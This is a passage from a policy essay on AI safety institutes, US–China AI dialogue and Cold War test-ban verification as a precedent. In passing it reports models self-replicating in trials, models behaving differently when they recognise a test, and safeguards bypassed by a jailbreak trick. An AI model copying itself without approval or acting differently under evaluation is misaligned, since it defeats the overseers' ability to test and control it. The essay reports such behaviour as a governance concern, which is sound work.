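The scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 recommended a monitoring system that nobody had tried out. Governments that want evidence about AI can instead start by testing the models, and several have set up AI safety institutes to do this. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of these institutes, which includes the United States but not China.

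### What an institute does

An institute gives a model difficult tasks, records how far it gets and checks whether its safeguards make it refuse harmful requests. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One task, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers.

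NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

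*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share unreleased models and relies on their goodwill. Even so, the institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

The American institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. It has had no permanent director since the summer, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this arrangement will politicise the institute's findings, while others hope it will bring it more money and attention.

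The US AI Safety Institute has also changed its name twice. It became CAISI in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

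### The network since 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They planned to work together on research, testing, guidance and help for countries with less expertise.

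After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its membership has not changed, but Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes a narrower job, working out how to test AI systems well, and probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. In February NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

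The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is mainly for independent evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its advice to decide what a test is for, keep the settings comparable, make a proper effort to draw out what the model can do, and log the results. The members' next subject is AI agents.

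More countries are setting up institutes. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create one, after a public debate about whether criminals could use Claude Mythos against the country's banks. Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government has not yet decided what will happen when its researchers find a serious risk. The network cannot tell any member's government what to do about a test result.

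### What the joint tests found

The network has run at least three joint testing exercises, all mainly about testing methods. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, which tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, and the members presented it at the San Francisco meeting. The tests covered academic knowledge, several languages, and whether the model invented facts when summarising text. The institutes found that small differences in how they set up the same test could change the score.

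Singapore led the second exercise, which the members completed in 2025. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on several thousand translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. The prompts asked for help with crimes or for private information, among other things. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. The members used another AI model to grade the answers, but it made enough mistakes that people had to check its grading.

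The third exercise, in mid-2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive data, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. The testers learned that they had to read the record of each agent's steps, because an agent could do something unsafe on the way to a harmless-looking result.

These lessons are useful, but they concern testing methods, and the models were already public. Institutes have examined unreleased models together only outside the network's exercises. The British and American institutes, for example, tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

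### China's separate association

China was outside the network from the start. The idea for the network came from a statement that ten governments and the EU issued in Seoul in May 2024, and China was not among them. China also had no institute to represent it when the US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting that November.

The network gained a counterpart in February 2025, when Chinese experts presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris around the time of the AI Action Summit. Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry.

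CnAISDA cannot write binding standards, delay a release or order a company to submit a model for testing. Those jobs belong to bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration and TC260. But some of CnAISDA's member institutions do test models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a study of frontier risks, for which it ran the same tests on Chinese and American models.

CnAISDA's contact with foreign institutes seems to happen mostly between individuals. People from its institutions meet foreign officials at IDAIS and at the research exchanges that Singapore hosts. Neither CnAISDA nor any member of the network seems to have announced a joint test with the other.

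The lack of a Chinese institute no longer explains China's absence from the network. The American institute's current mandate probably explains more. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's duties, which include assessing "adversary" systems, looking for hidden backdoors in them, and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". An institute with those duties could hardly sponsor China's membership. Beijing also has reasons to stay away, since the United States and its partners have already written the network's methods.

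### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the US institute published its first evaluation of Chinese models, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model did better on almost every benchmark. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The testers also counted how often each model repeated misleading Communist Party narratives.

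Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese scientist reading the announcement would have had good reason to doubt that the testers were neutral.

The later evaluations are more even-handed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put that model about eight months behind the best American ones, but found it cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

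NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released. The model seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting attempts to hijack it, but its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models.

Britain's institute, UK AISI, also tested GLM-5.2. It found the model about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, which matched CAISI's estimate, and closer to the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. Japan's institute published an evaluation of the next version, GLM-5.3, on 30 October. The evaluation found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) on the news site 日本時事新聞. Both institutes belong to American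 allies, but they had no obvious reason to flatter or disparage a Chinese company, and the British result is good evidence that the American measurements were sound.

The choice of what to publish is harder to defend. Every evaluation of a particular model that NIST lists for 2026 is of a Chinese model, with American models included only for comparison. In June, officials reportedly ordered a halt to publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). Some work has still appeared since then. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results came out in July, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on new draft guidance on 24 November. ABC News therefore overstated the halt when it reported in November that the institute had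 stopped publishing its research altogether. In practice, the halt seems to apply mainly to reports on American models.

Beijing could therefore accept every number the institute has published and still regard the programme as a way of competing with China. The institute would be much more convincing if it published the weaknesses of American models in the same detail, but American companies might then stop sharing their models with it.

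### The Group of Scientific Experts

The network's closest Cold War parallel began in Geneva in July 1976, when the UN-backed disarmament conference accepted a Swedish proposal for a group of seismologists, the Group of Scientific Experts. Governments from both blocs and from neutral countries appointed its members. The group was to design a worldwide system for exchanging data on earthquakes and underground explosions. Its mandate did not allow it to judge whether the system would be good enough to verify a nuclear test ban, which kept the most political question out of the meetings.

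The group met for twenty years, including long periods when no test ban was under negotiation. It tried out its design three times.

| Test | Countries | What they exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1984 | 37 | Basic measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was |
| April–June 1991 | 34 | Full recordings, through centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| From January 1995 | About 60 in time | Continuous recordings, through one centre in Virginia |

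The group learned from each test. In the 1984 test, too many of the stations were in Europe and North America, and the basic measurements left many signals unexplained. Soviet officials had long resisted the routine exchange of full recordings, but dropped their objection in the second half of the 1980s, around the time American scientists set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan. The 1991 test showed that four centres spent too much effort reconciling their results, so the group replaced them with one. The experts of 1958 had not agreed on any way to make such corrections.

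Negotiations on a complete test ban began in January 1994, and the group's 1995 trial of its monitoring system was running while diplomats worked on the text. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, adopted much of the group's design, with 50 primary seismic stations and 120 auxiliary ones. The treaty has never entered into force, but its monitoring stations have detected every North Korean nuclear test. The end of the Cold War did far more than the seismologists to make governments want a ban, but because of the group's work, negotiators didn't have to design a monitoring system from scratch in two years.

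### A magnitude and a score

The group had both rivals inside it, and its members agreed on what they were measuring. A common formula for the magnitude of a distant event is

*m* = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *Q*

where *A* is the size of the ground movement, *T* is the time one wave takes to pass and *Q* is a standard correction for the event's distance and depth. A seismologist in Moscow and another in Washington could apply it to their own recordings and get similar answers. If they did not, they could compare the recordings to find out why.

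CAISI has something that looks similar for AI. It gives each model a capability level, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the probability of success is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values that best fit the results. On its published scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it more than nine times out of ten.

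But θ depends on which tasks the testers choose and how they weight them. V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier on DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks, but level with one released eight months earlier on CAISI's. The results can differ in this way without either side having made a mistake. The score also depends on the tools, time and number of attempts that a model gets. Unlike an earthquake, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

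The contrast has exceptions. Seismologists agreed about magnitudes but argued for years about how large an explosion a given magnitude implied, because hard rock in Kazakhstan carried waves better than the ground in Nevada. Partly because of this, some American officials accused Moscow of exceeding an agreed limit on the size of tests. Some AI tests also have results that are hard to dispute. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model either takes full control of the program or fails to. Kimi K3 never took full control, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

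### Whether allies should go first

One argument for leaving China out, at least at first, is speed. The Group of Scientific Experts worked by consensus, so a single government could delay it, and it took eight years to run its first full test. The institutes had run a joint test by their first meeting and completed two more within about eight months. Members who trust each other can also share dangerous material, such as questions about making biological weapons, that none would show to a rival. The institutes could agree on good methods now and invite China later.

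This is a reasonable argument for the joint tests, but the network has been no faster at agreeing on guidance. Its first best-practice document took 20 months, about as long as the seismologists needed for their first report in 1978, which Soviet and American members wrote together. The more serious problem is that Cai Cuihong's objection to being "folded passively" into American rules would apply to any methods the allies finished without Chinese help. China is also writing its own standards, and the two systems will become harder to reconcile as companies and regulators get used to them.

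CnAISDA's members could join a single exercise without anyone having to reveal secrets or admit China to the network. Singapore's institute, which already hosts scientists from both sides, could pick one Chinese and one American open-weight model and a public benchmark such as ExploitBench. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the British institute would each run the test, then exchange their full logs. Both sides could then investigate any disagreement about the scores.

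Such an exercise would also be a first step towards mutual recognition, which Zhou Bowen has called for in his role at TC260. Governments already do this for products such as telephones, where a regulator accepts test results from an approved laboratory in another country without repeating the test. For AI models, both countries would need to use the same procedure and trust the other's laboratory to be competent and report honestly. The network's guidance helps with the procedure, and repeating a sample of each other's tests on open-weight models would help each country judge the other's competence and honesty.

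Test results on closed models are much harder to check. A Chinese laboratory could not repeat an American test on an unreleased model without the developer's permission, so it would have to take the result on trust. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute advises evaluators to be as open as possible about their methods but to withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get round safeguards. Another government would often need those details to check the result.

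## Proposals that are ready for use

Scientists with good evidence and a way to reach officials still need something definite to propose. Leaders have little time after a shock, so a negotiator will probably start from whatever text already exists. Five questions help to separate a ready proposal from a good idea:

- Is there a written text?
- Have named people from both countries signed it?
- Does it state exactly who must do what?
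- Could the other side check that they did it?
- Does an official body stand ready to receive it?

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, gives two examples of agreements that failed on the later questions. In 2015 the American and Chinese governments promised not to "knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise depended on intent, and neither government trusted the other to judge that. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the US defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

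### The IDAIS statements

At Ditchley Park, scientists called for red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies if crossed (IDAIS, 2023). They later agreed on specific lines in Beijing, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The statement would forbid AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. Systems should not unduly increase their own power or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. They should also be unable to keep misleading their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines.

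Governments would enforce the lines by registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries would have to pass an international audit of their rules before their companies could sell AI abroad. The scientists also want developers and governments to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety, which is the only number in the text. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" the next day, but this did not commit them to anything.

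The Venice statement, which Gardels reproduces, has three parts. The first is emergency preparedness. A new international body would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that countries adopt a minimum set of measures. These are model registration, disclosure, and "tripwires", or agreed signs of danger that trigger a response. The scientists did not suggest who would belong to the body or how it would make decisions.

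The second part, the safety assurance framework, is the most detailed. A developer would have to give its own government a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is unlikely to cause harm. For the most capable models, independent experts might have to approve the case before training could continue. Developers would keep monitoring models after release, and automatic checks would shut a model down if someone ran it in conditions the safety case did not cover. Each country could start without a treaty and ask for mutual recognition later.

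The third part is research on verification, paid for by independent funds. It would develop ways to check a developer's test results, and eventually another country's claims, without revealing secrets. The methods include outside audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. Governments could begin this work before agreeing to any limits, but the funds are meant to grow to a third of all spending on AI research and development. A negotiator would need a much smaller initial sum and a specific problem to spend it on first.

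In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists again asked for safety assurance, along with research on systems that are safe by design. They also asked for "global verifiable red lines". These would cover how AI systems behave, whereas most of the Beijing red lines cover their capabilities. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that much of the statement repeats earlier ones, but that its warning about systems already undermining human control was new.

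A Chinese framework published the same week by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI went further towards setting thresholds. It gives red lines and early-warning indicators for seven dangers, including self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory then checked 18 models against them. A negotiator could borrow from this framework, but it has no American co-author.

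The London statement of April 2026, which Tsinghua AIR published in full, deals with cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors. The scientists want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write those levels into a "legal compact", but they do not propose any levels themselves.

They also call for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, which is probably the measure most ready for use in any IDAIS statement. The companies that make DNA to order would check each request for dangerous sequences. A regulator can test compliance by placing a suspicious order and seeing whether the company fills it.

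### One red line in full

The first Beijing red line is that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and help. It covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. A negotiator would still have to settle at least five points.

Read literally, the line forbids an AI system from being able to copy itself, not only from doing so. In December 2024 Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had copied themselves in at least half of trials when given suitable tools and instructions. On that reading, models that anyone could download had crossed the line within nine months of the Beijing meeting.

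A ban on an ability also needs a rule for testing. Suppose that a model has a 2 per cent chance of copying itself each time it tries. The chance that testers see this at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.98*ⁿ*

which is about 18 per cent for ten attempts and 87 per cent for a hundred. A Chinese laboratory that made ten attempts and an American one that made a hundred could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Forbidding the act, as the Shanghai statement suggests, avoids some of this trouble.

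An engineer's approval might cover one change to a model, one training run or a month of automated research. The text also requires human "assistance", so a company whose AI designed and ran its own experiments might break the rule even if a manager approved each one. This could soon affect the leading companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

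Retraining a model clearly counts as "improvement", but an agent rewriting its own instructions may not. Defining "similar" ability requires a list of tests and a margin, such as 90 per cent of the original model's score.

The rule could cover every model or only those above some threshold, and could include or exclude models that a company uses only internally.

A company can shut down every copy of a model on its own servers, as the scientists at Ditchley wanted, but not the copies that people have downloaded.

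A usable clause, with invented numbers, might read: "A developer shall not allow a registered model to start a copy of itself outside the developer's computers, or to start a training run costing more than $100,000, unless a named employee has approved that copy or run. The developer shall report any breach to its government within 24 hours, and that government shall inform the other within 48." This is much narrower than what the scientists signed, and some of them would probably think it too weak, but officials could start negotiating the numbers the day they received it.

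They would still have trouble checking compliance, because the evidence would be in the developer's own logs. AI has no accepted equivalent of the sealed seismic stations, or "black boxes", that American and Soviet scientists proposed in 1962. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how outsiders could check a system without seeing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or other trade secrets.

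A rule of this kind has some support in both countries. Concordia AI reports that Zheng Nanning warned, three months after lecturing the Politburo, that AI that runs its own training could exceed human control. In September 2026, three civil society groups used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge governments to limit such self-improvement.

### Research priorities, shared terms and incident notices

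The Singapore research consensus began in 2025 with over 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Company staff also contributed to the consensus. The latest version, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), had two contributors from CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry. It is, in its own words, "not a policy document", and everyone contributed as an individual.

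Its list of research topics could still serve as an agenda for technical talks. The topics include tests that work even when a model detects that it is being tested, retraining open-weight models to find out how dangerous they could become, and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. The contributors also point out that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. To prevent similar incidents, governments need rules and incentives more than research.

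Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue found early on that without shared definitions they could not tell exactly what the other side meant (Brookings, 2025). Each team therefore wrote its own definitions, and the two sets appear side by side. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) came out in August 2024 and had gained ten terms by January 2026. Nine of those came from a February 2025 meeting in Munich, where the teams had proposed 20, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

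This is slow, but it can prevent misunderstandings. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), "weapon" covers devices used directly to kill, destroy or defend, while "weapons and equipment" also covers related technical equipment. Software that only recommends targets would probably fall under only the second term, so whether an agreement on AI weapons includes it could depend on which Chinese phrase is used. Kimmel also warns that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may partly mean protection from foreign threats.

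Members of both delegations have also written jointly about military AI in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Brookings had said in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the dialogue was meant to find areas ripe for the two countries to discuss, which comes before drafting obligations.

Official arrangements for incident notification are further along than the experts' texts. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced a channel for AI incidents as well as a regular dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Whoever first thought of the channel, the two governments could use it to take up proposals on incident notification. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests "selective sharing", in which the two governments begin with limited or even public information about incidents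 and add to it over time.

A more ambitious plan came in October. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would also keep a registry of serious incidents and eventually make it public. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. A registry would help even if he is right, because engineers also learn from each other's failures.

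No group with members from both countries seems to have published a notification text that defines an incident, sets a deadline and lists what a warning must contain. Concordia AI, Carnegie, two Tsinghua centres and others held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination in Shanghai in July 2025, but they met under the Chatham House Rule.

| Proposal | Written text | Named people on both sides | Specific duty | Can be checked | Official receiver |
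|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red lines | Yes | Yes | No | In part | No |
| Venice: emergency preparedness | Yes | Yes | In part | In part | No |
| Venice: safety assurance | Yes | Yes | In part | In part | National regulators, in part |
| Venice: verification research | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes, through spending | No |
| Shanghai red lines | Yes | Yes | No | Not yet | No |
| London: cyber thresholds | Yes | Yes | No | In part | US–China dialogue, in part |
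| London: DNA screening | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | National regulators, in part |
| Singapore consensus | Yes | Yes, as contributors | None | Not applicable | Research funders, in part |
| Brookings–Tsinghua glossary | Yes, in parallel | Yes, as two teams | None | Not applicable | US–China dialogue |
| Incident notification | No joint text | No | No | In part | US–China incident channel |

These ratings are judgements, and a reader could reasonably move several of them up or down a step. DNA screening rates highest, partly because it regulates an existing industry and doesn't require agreement on how to measure AI.

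### Where official documents overlap

Signatures from scientists do not show what governments would accept. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. It leaves out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people.

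Researchers who read both languages went through the documents line by line and sorted 430 quotations by the risk or policy they mentioned. Two of them independently rated the overlap on each topic. They called it strong if most of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it diverged. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often their initial ratings agreed.

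| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting a range of interested groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias and others | Model evaluations, outside audits, licensing and registration, and others |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, information disclosure, liability and others |

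The strongest agreement was on fairly uncontroversial subjects. On dangerous capabilities, a Chinese standards body mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft but dropped the mention from a later one. CAICT tested models for hazardous chemicals but classed the subject as a content problem, alongside gambling and pornography. The researchers found some concern about self-replication in China and much more discussion of it in the United States.

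Among the Venice proposals, registration and audits have some support in both countries' documents. Safety cases look less promising because they depend on risk assessments, on which the documents overlap only weakly.

The study is also dated. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 come from executive branch documents, including many from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. Chinese concern about dangerous capabilities has probably grown since. Concordia AI reports that CAICT's head warned in July 2025 that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear technology. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which benefits from evidence that dialogue is promising, but he and his colleagues report the weak overlaps as plainly as the strong ones.

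### What former officials think is feasible

Kimmel polled thirteen people on twelve possible topics for official AI talks and published the poll in ChinaTalk in September 2026. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on Track II dialogues or AI safety. They gave each topic two scores from 1 to 5, one for the chance of meaningful progress and one for how much the topic mattered in reducing serious risks.

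Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials gave only two topics a feasibility rating above half: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful on nearly every topic and considered the problems more urgent.

Four topics did best on feasibility and value combined: the use of AI to make chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Three of the four are close to the subjects of the London statement. Kimmel recommends a working group on one or two of them, starting with inexpensive exchanges of information.

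With only 13 respondents, one answer can change an average noticeably. If one former official had answered 4 instead of 2 on a topic, the former officials' average would have risen by almost 0.3 points, enough to move a borderline topic past the halfway mark. Kimmel chose the participants from his professional contacts and, for the second group, referrals, so they may share his outlook. He did not poll former Chinese officials as a group, so the poll is a poor guide to what Beijing would accept.

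The gap between the groups is more informative than the exact ratings, but it has at least two possible explanations. The former officials have watched many talks fail and may know better what can be achieved. They may also be judging a new subject by those failures, while people who run dialogues have an interest in believing that dialogues work.

### Modest exchange or treaty texts

Some experts think negotiable texts are the wrong goal for now. MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical specialists about risks, tests and safeguards, without bargaining or trying to agree on shared norms. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful for its own reasons. They take the idea of such "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan and regard the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as an example. Red lines could come later, once the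 two sides had built some trust.

James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told China Daily that he doubts arms control suits AI at this stage because the countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data they would need. Kimmel adds that China may regard a proposed deal as a hidden attempt to hold it back. Sheehan suggests an exchange on how to build test environments that a model cannot escape. This exchange would avoid most of these problems and could improve safety within months.

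Others want more from the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander cite McGuire, who wants agreements that somewhat limit AI development in both countries, and the analyst Paul Triolo, who wants a crisis mechanism with defined red lines. The 400 scientists argued that voluntary commitments are not enough. A month earlier, six American companies had signed a White House accord with no formal means of enforcement. The same objection applies to parallel action, because a country that learns about a good safeguard can still decide not to use it.

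The sceptics are probably right that a draft treaty should be kept out of the first official meetings, because it could easily turn those meetings into an argument about containing China. Their case against unofficial groups drafting texts in the meantime is weaker. The Group of Scientific Experts, for example, designed its monitoring system without first having to persuade governments to want a test ban.

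The Brookings–Tsinghua members could sensibly start with a notification form. They could define three levels of incident, list the facts that a first warning should include and propose a deadline for each level. This should satisfy the sceptics, because neither country would have to slow its AI development. Each country could also partly check whether the other was reporting incidents by comparing the warnings it received with incidents that later became public.

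## What Cold War scientists delivered after a crisis

Twice during the Cold War, scientists had already made or started a plan for monitoring underground nuclear tests when a crisis frightened their leaders. The first plan was a few weeks old when the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962. The second was still being developed when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. Each plan reached the Soviet leader of the time, who acted on it, but neither led directly to a ban on underground tests.

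### The black boxes of 1962

Underground explosions are hard to tell apart from earthquakes using distant seismometers, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet government resisted. Bevard (1962) reported in The Harvard Crimson that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, said at a panel discussion on that year's Pugwash meetings that the Russians saw secrecy as making up for the larger number of American missiles.

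At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London on 3–7 September 1962, American and Soviet scientists signed a statement in favour of sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes". The unstaffed stations would stand on the territory of the nuclear powers, and their seals would make it hard for the host country to tamper with the seismic records.

The London conference produced a useful text despite its format. Dyson (1962), in *Pugwash 1962*, called it "inevitably a total failure" as a way of getting to know the Russians, because hundreds of people sat in rows in a lecture hall. He much preferred the ninth conference, held in Cambridge the week before, where groups of ten or fifteen talked in students' sitting rooms. His group there spent its last day haggling over an agreed statement, which the Soviet scientists said they would circulate at a high level in their government. Dyson thought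 the day was wasted. But Khrushchev knew about the black boxes within three weeks of the London meeting, so the Soviet scientists may have been right to want a written statement.

On 28 September, Khrushchev (1962) accepted the idea in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*. He offered two or three automatic stations on each nuclear power's territory, in the areas with the most earthquakes, and others near the borders. He credited the suggestion to the British scientists Edward Bullard and William Penney, and noted that "very prominent" Americans had approved it. "So it appears that the scientists are already in agreement," he wrote, and he thought the governments could now move quickly.

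Khrushchev accepted the stations before Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba on 16 October, so the crisis cannot explain that decision. It may help explain why he later offered inspections. In September he still maintained that a ban needed no inspectors, but on 19 December he offered two or three inspections a year and wrote that the end of the Cuban crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests.

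Even this concession was partly a return to an old Soviet position. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union proposed three inspections in August 1960, when the Americans wanted 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961. The scientists gave Khrushchev a new technical idea, and the crisis probably made him more willing to revive a concession his government had dropped.

### How Moscow misread the number

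Khrushchev seems to have believed that Washington would accept two or three inspections, apparently because of two sets of conversations in the autumn of 1962.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, discussed inspections with Evgeny Fedorov, a geophysicist who had led the Soviet experts at Geneva in 1958. According to memoirs by members of the Kennedy administration, Wiesner told Fedorov that if Moscow offered a few inspections, Washington could reduce its own demand and they could settle somewhere in between. He was suggesting how to start bargaining, but Soviet officials could easily have mistaken the opening number for the final one, particularly because Wiesner worked in the White House.

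A similar story reached Washington through Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, who carried messages between the two capitals. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, Cousins reports that a Soviet contact named Zhukov said Wiesner had told him two or three inspections would be enough. Zhukov added that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy refused. This evidence is third-hand, and Zhukov had a reason to blame the Americans.

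The other conversations were between Arthur Dean, the American test ban negotiator, and Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. According to Khrushchev, Dean had said that the United States might accept two to four inspections a year. Dean (1963) denied this in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, writing that Kuznetsov had asked in late October about two or three stations and two or three inspections, and that Dean had replied "emphatically no".

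They met again shortly after the American elections of 6 November. Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev with the same numbers and reminded Dean of his earlier reference to a "small" number. Dean then explained what "small" meant. The American formula had been one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists thought there were at most 60 such tremors a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, and the formula allowed up to 20 inspections. Dean said that better instruments might bring the figure down to eight or ten. By his account, Kuznetsov answered, "then there can be no agreement."

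If Dean was right, the Soviet government knew the American number more than a month before Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy. Dean wrote his account three months after the conversation and was defending himself, but it is detailed, and another American diplomat had been in the room. The Soviet version also changed. In December Khrushchev claimed that Dean had mentioned two to four inspections, but in February Kuznetsov claimed that Dean had agreed to exactly three.

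Kuznetsov may have softened what he reported, or Khrushchev may have given more weight to what scientists told him than to an official negotiator's opening position. Khrushchev may also have exaggerated the misunderstanding to put pressure on Kennedy. But he probably believed that three inspections would be enough. *Memorandum from Thompson to Rusk, April 5* suggested that the Soviet military might have accepted three only because Khrushchev pressed them to. He would have had little reason to press them over an offer he expected Kennedy to reject.

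Vague wording made matters worse. In October, Kennedy had asked for a "modest number" of inspections to supplement the stations, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. Eight was modest to the United States, which had recently wanted 12 to 20, but two or three was already a lot to the Soviet Union, which had recently offered none.

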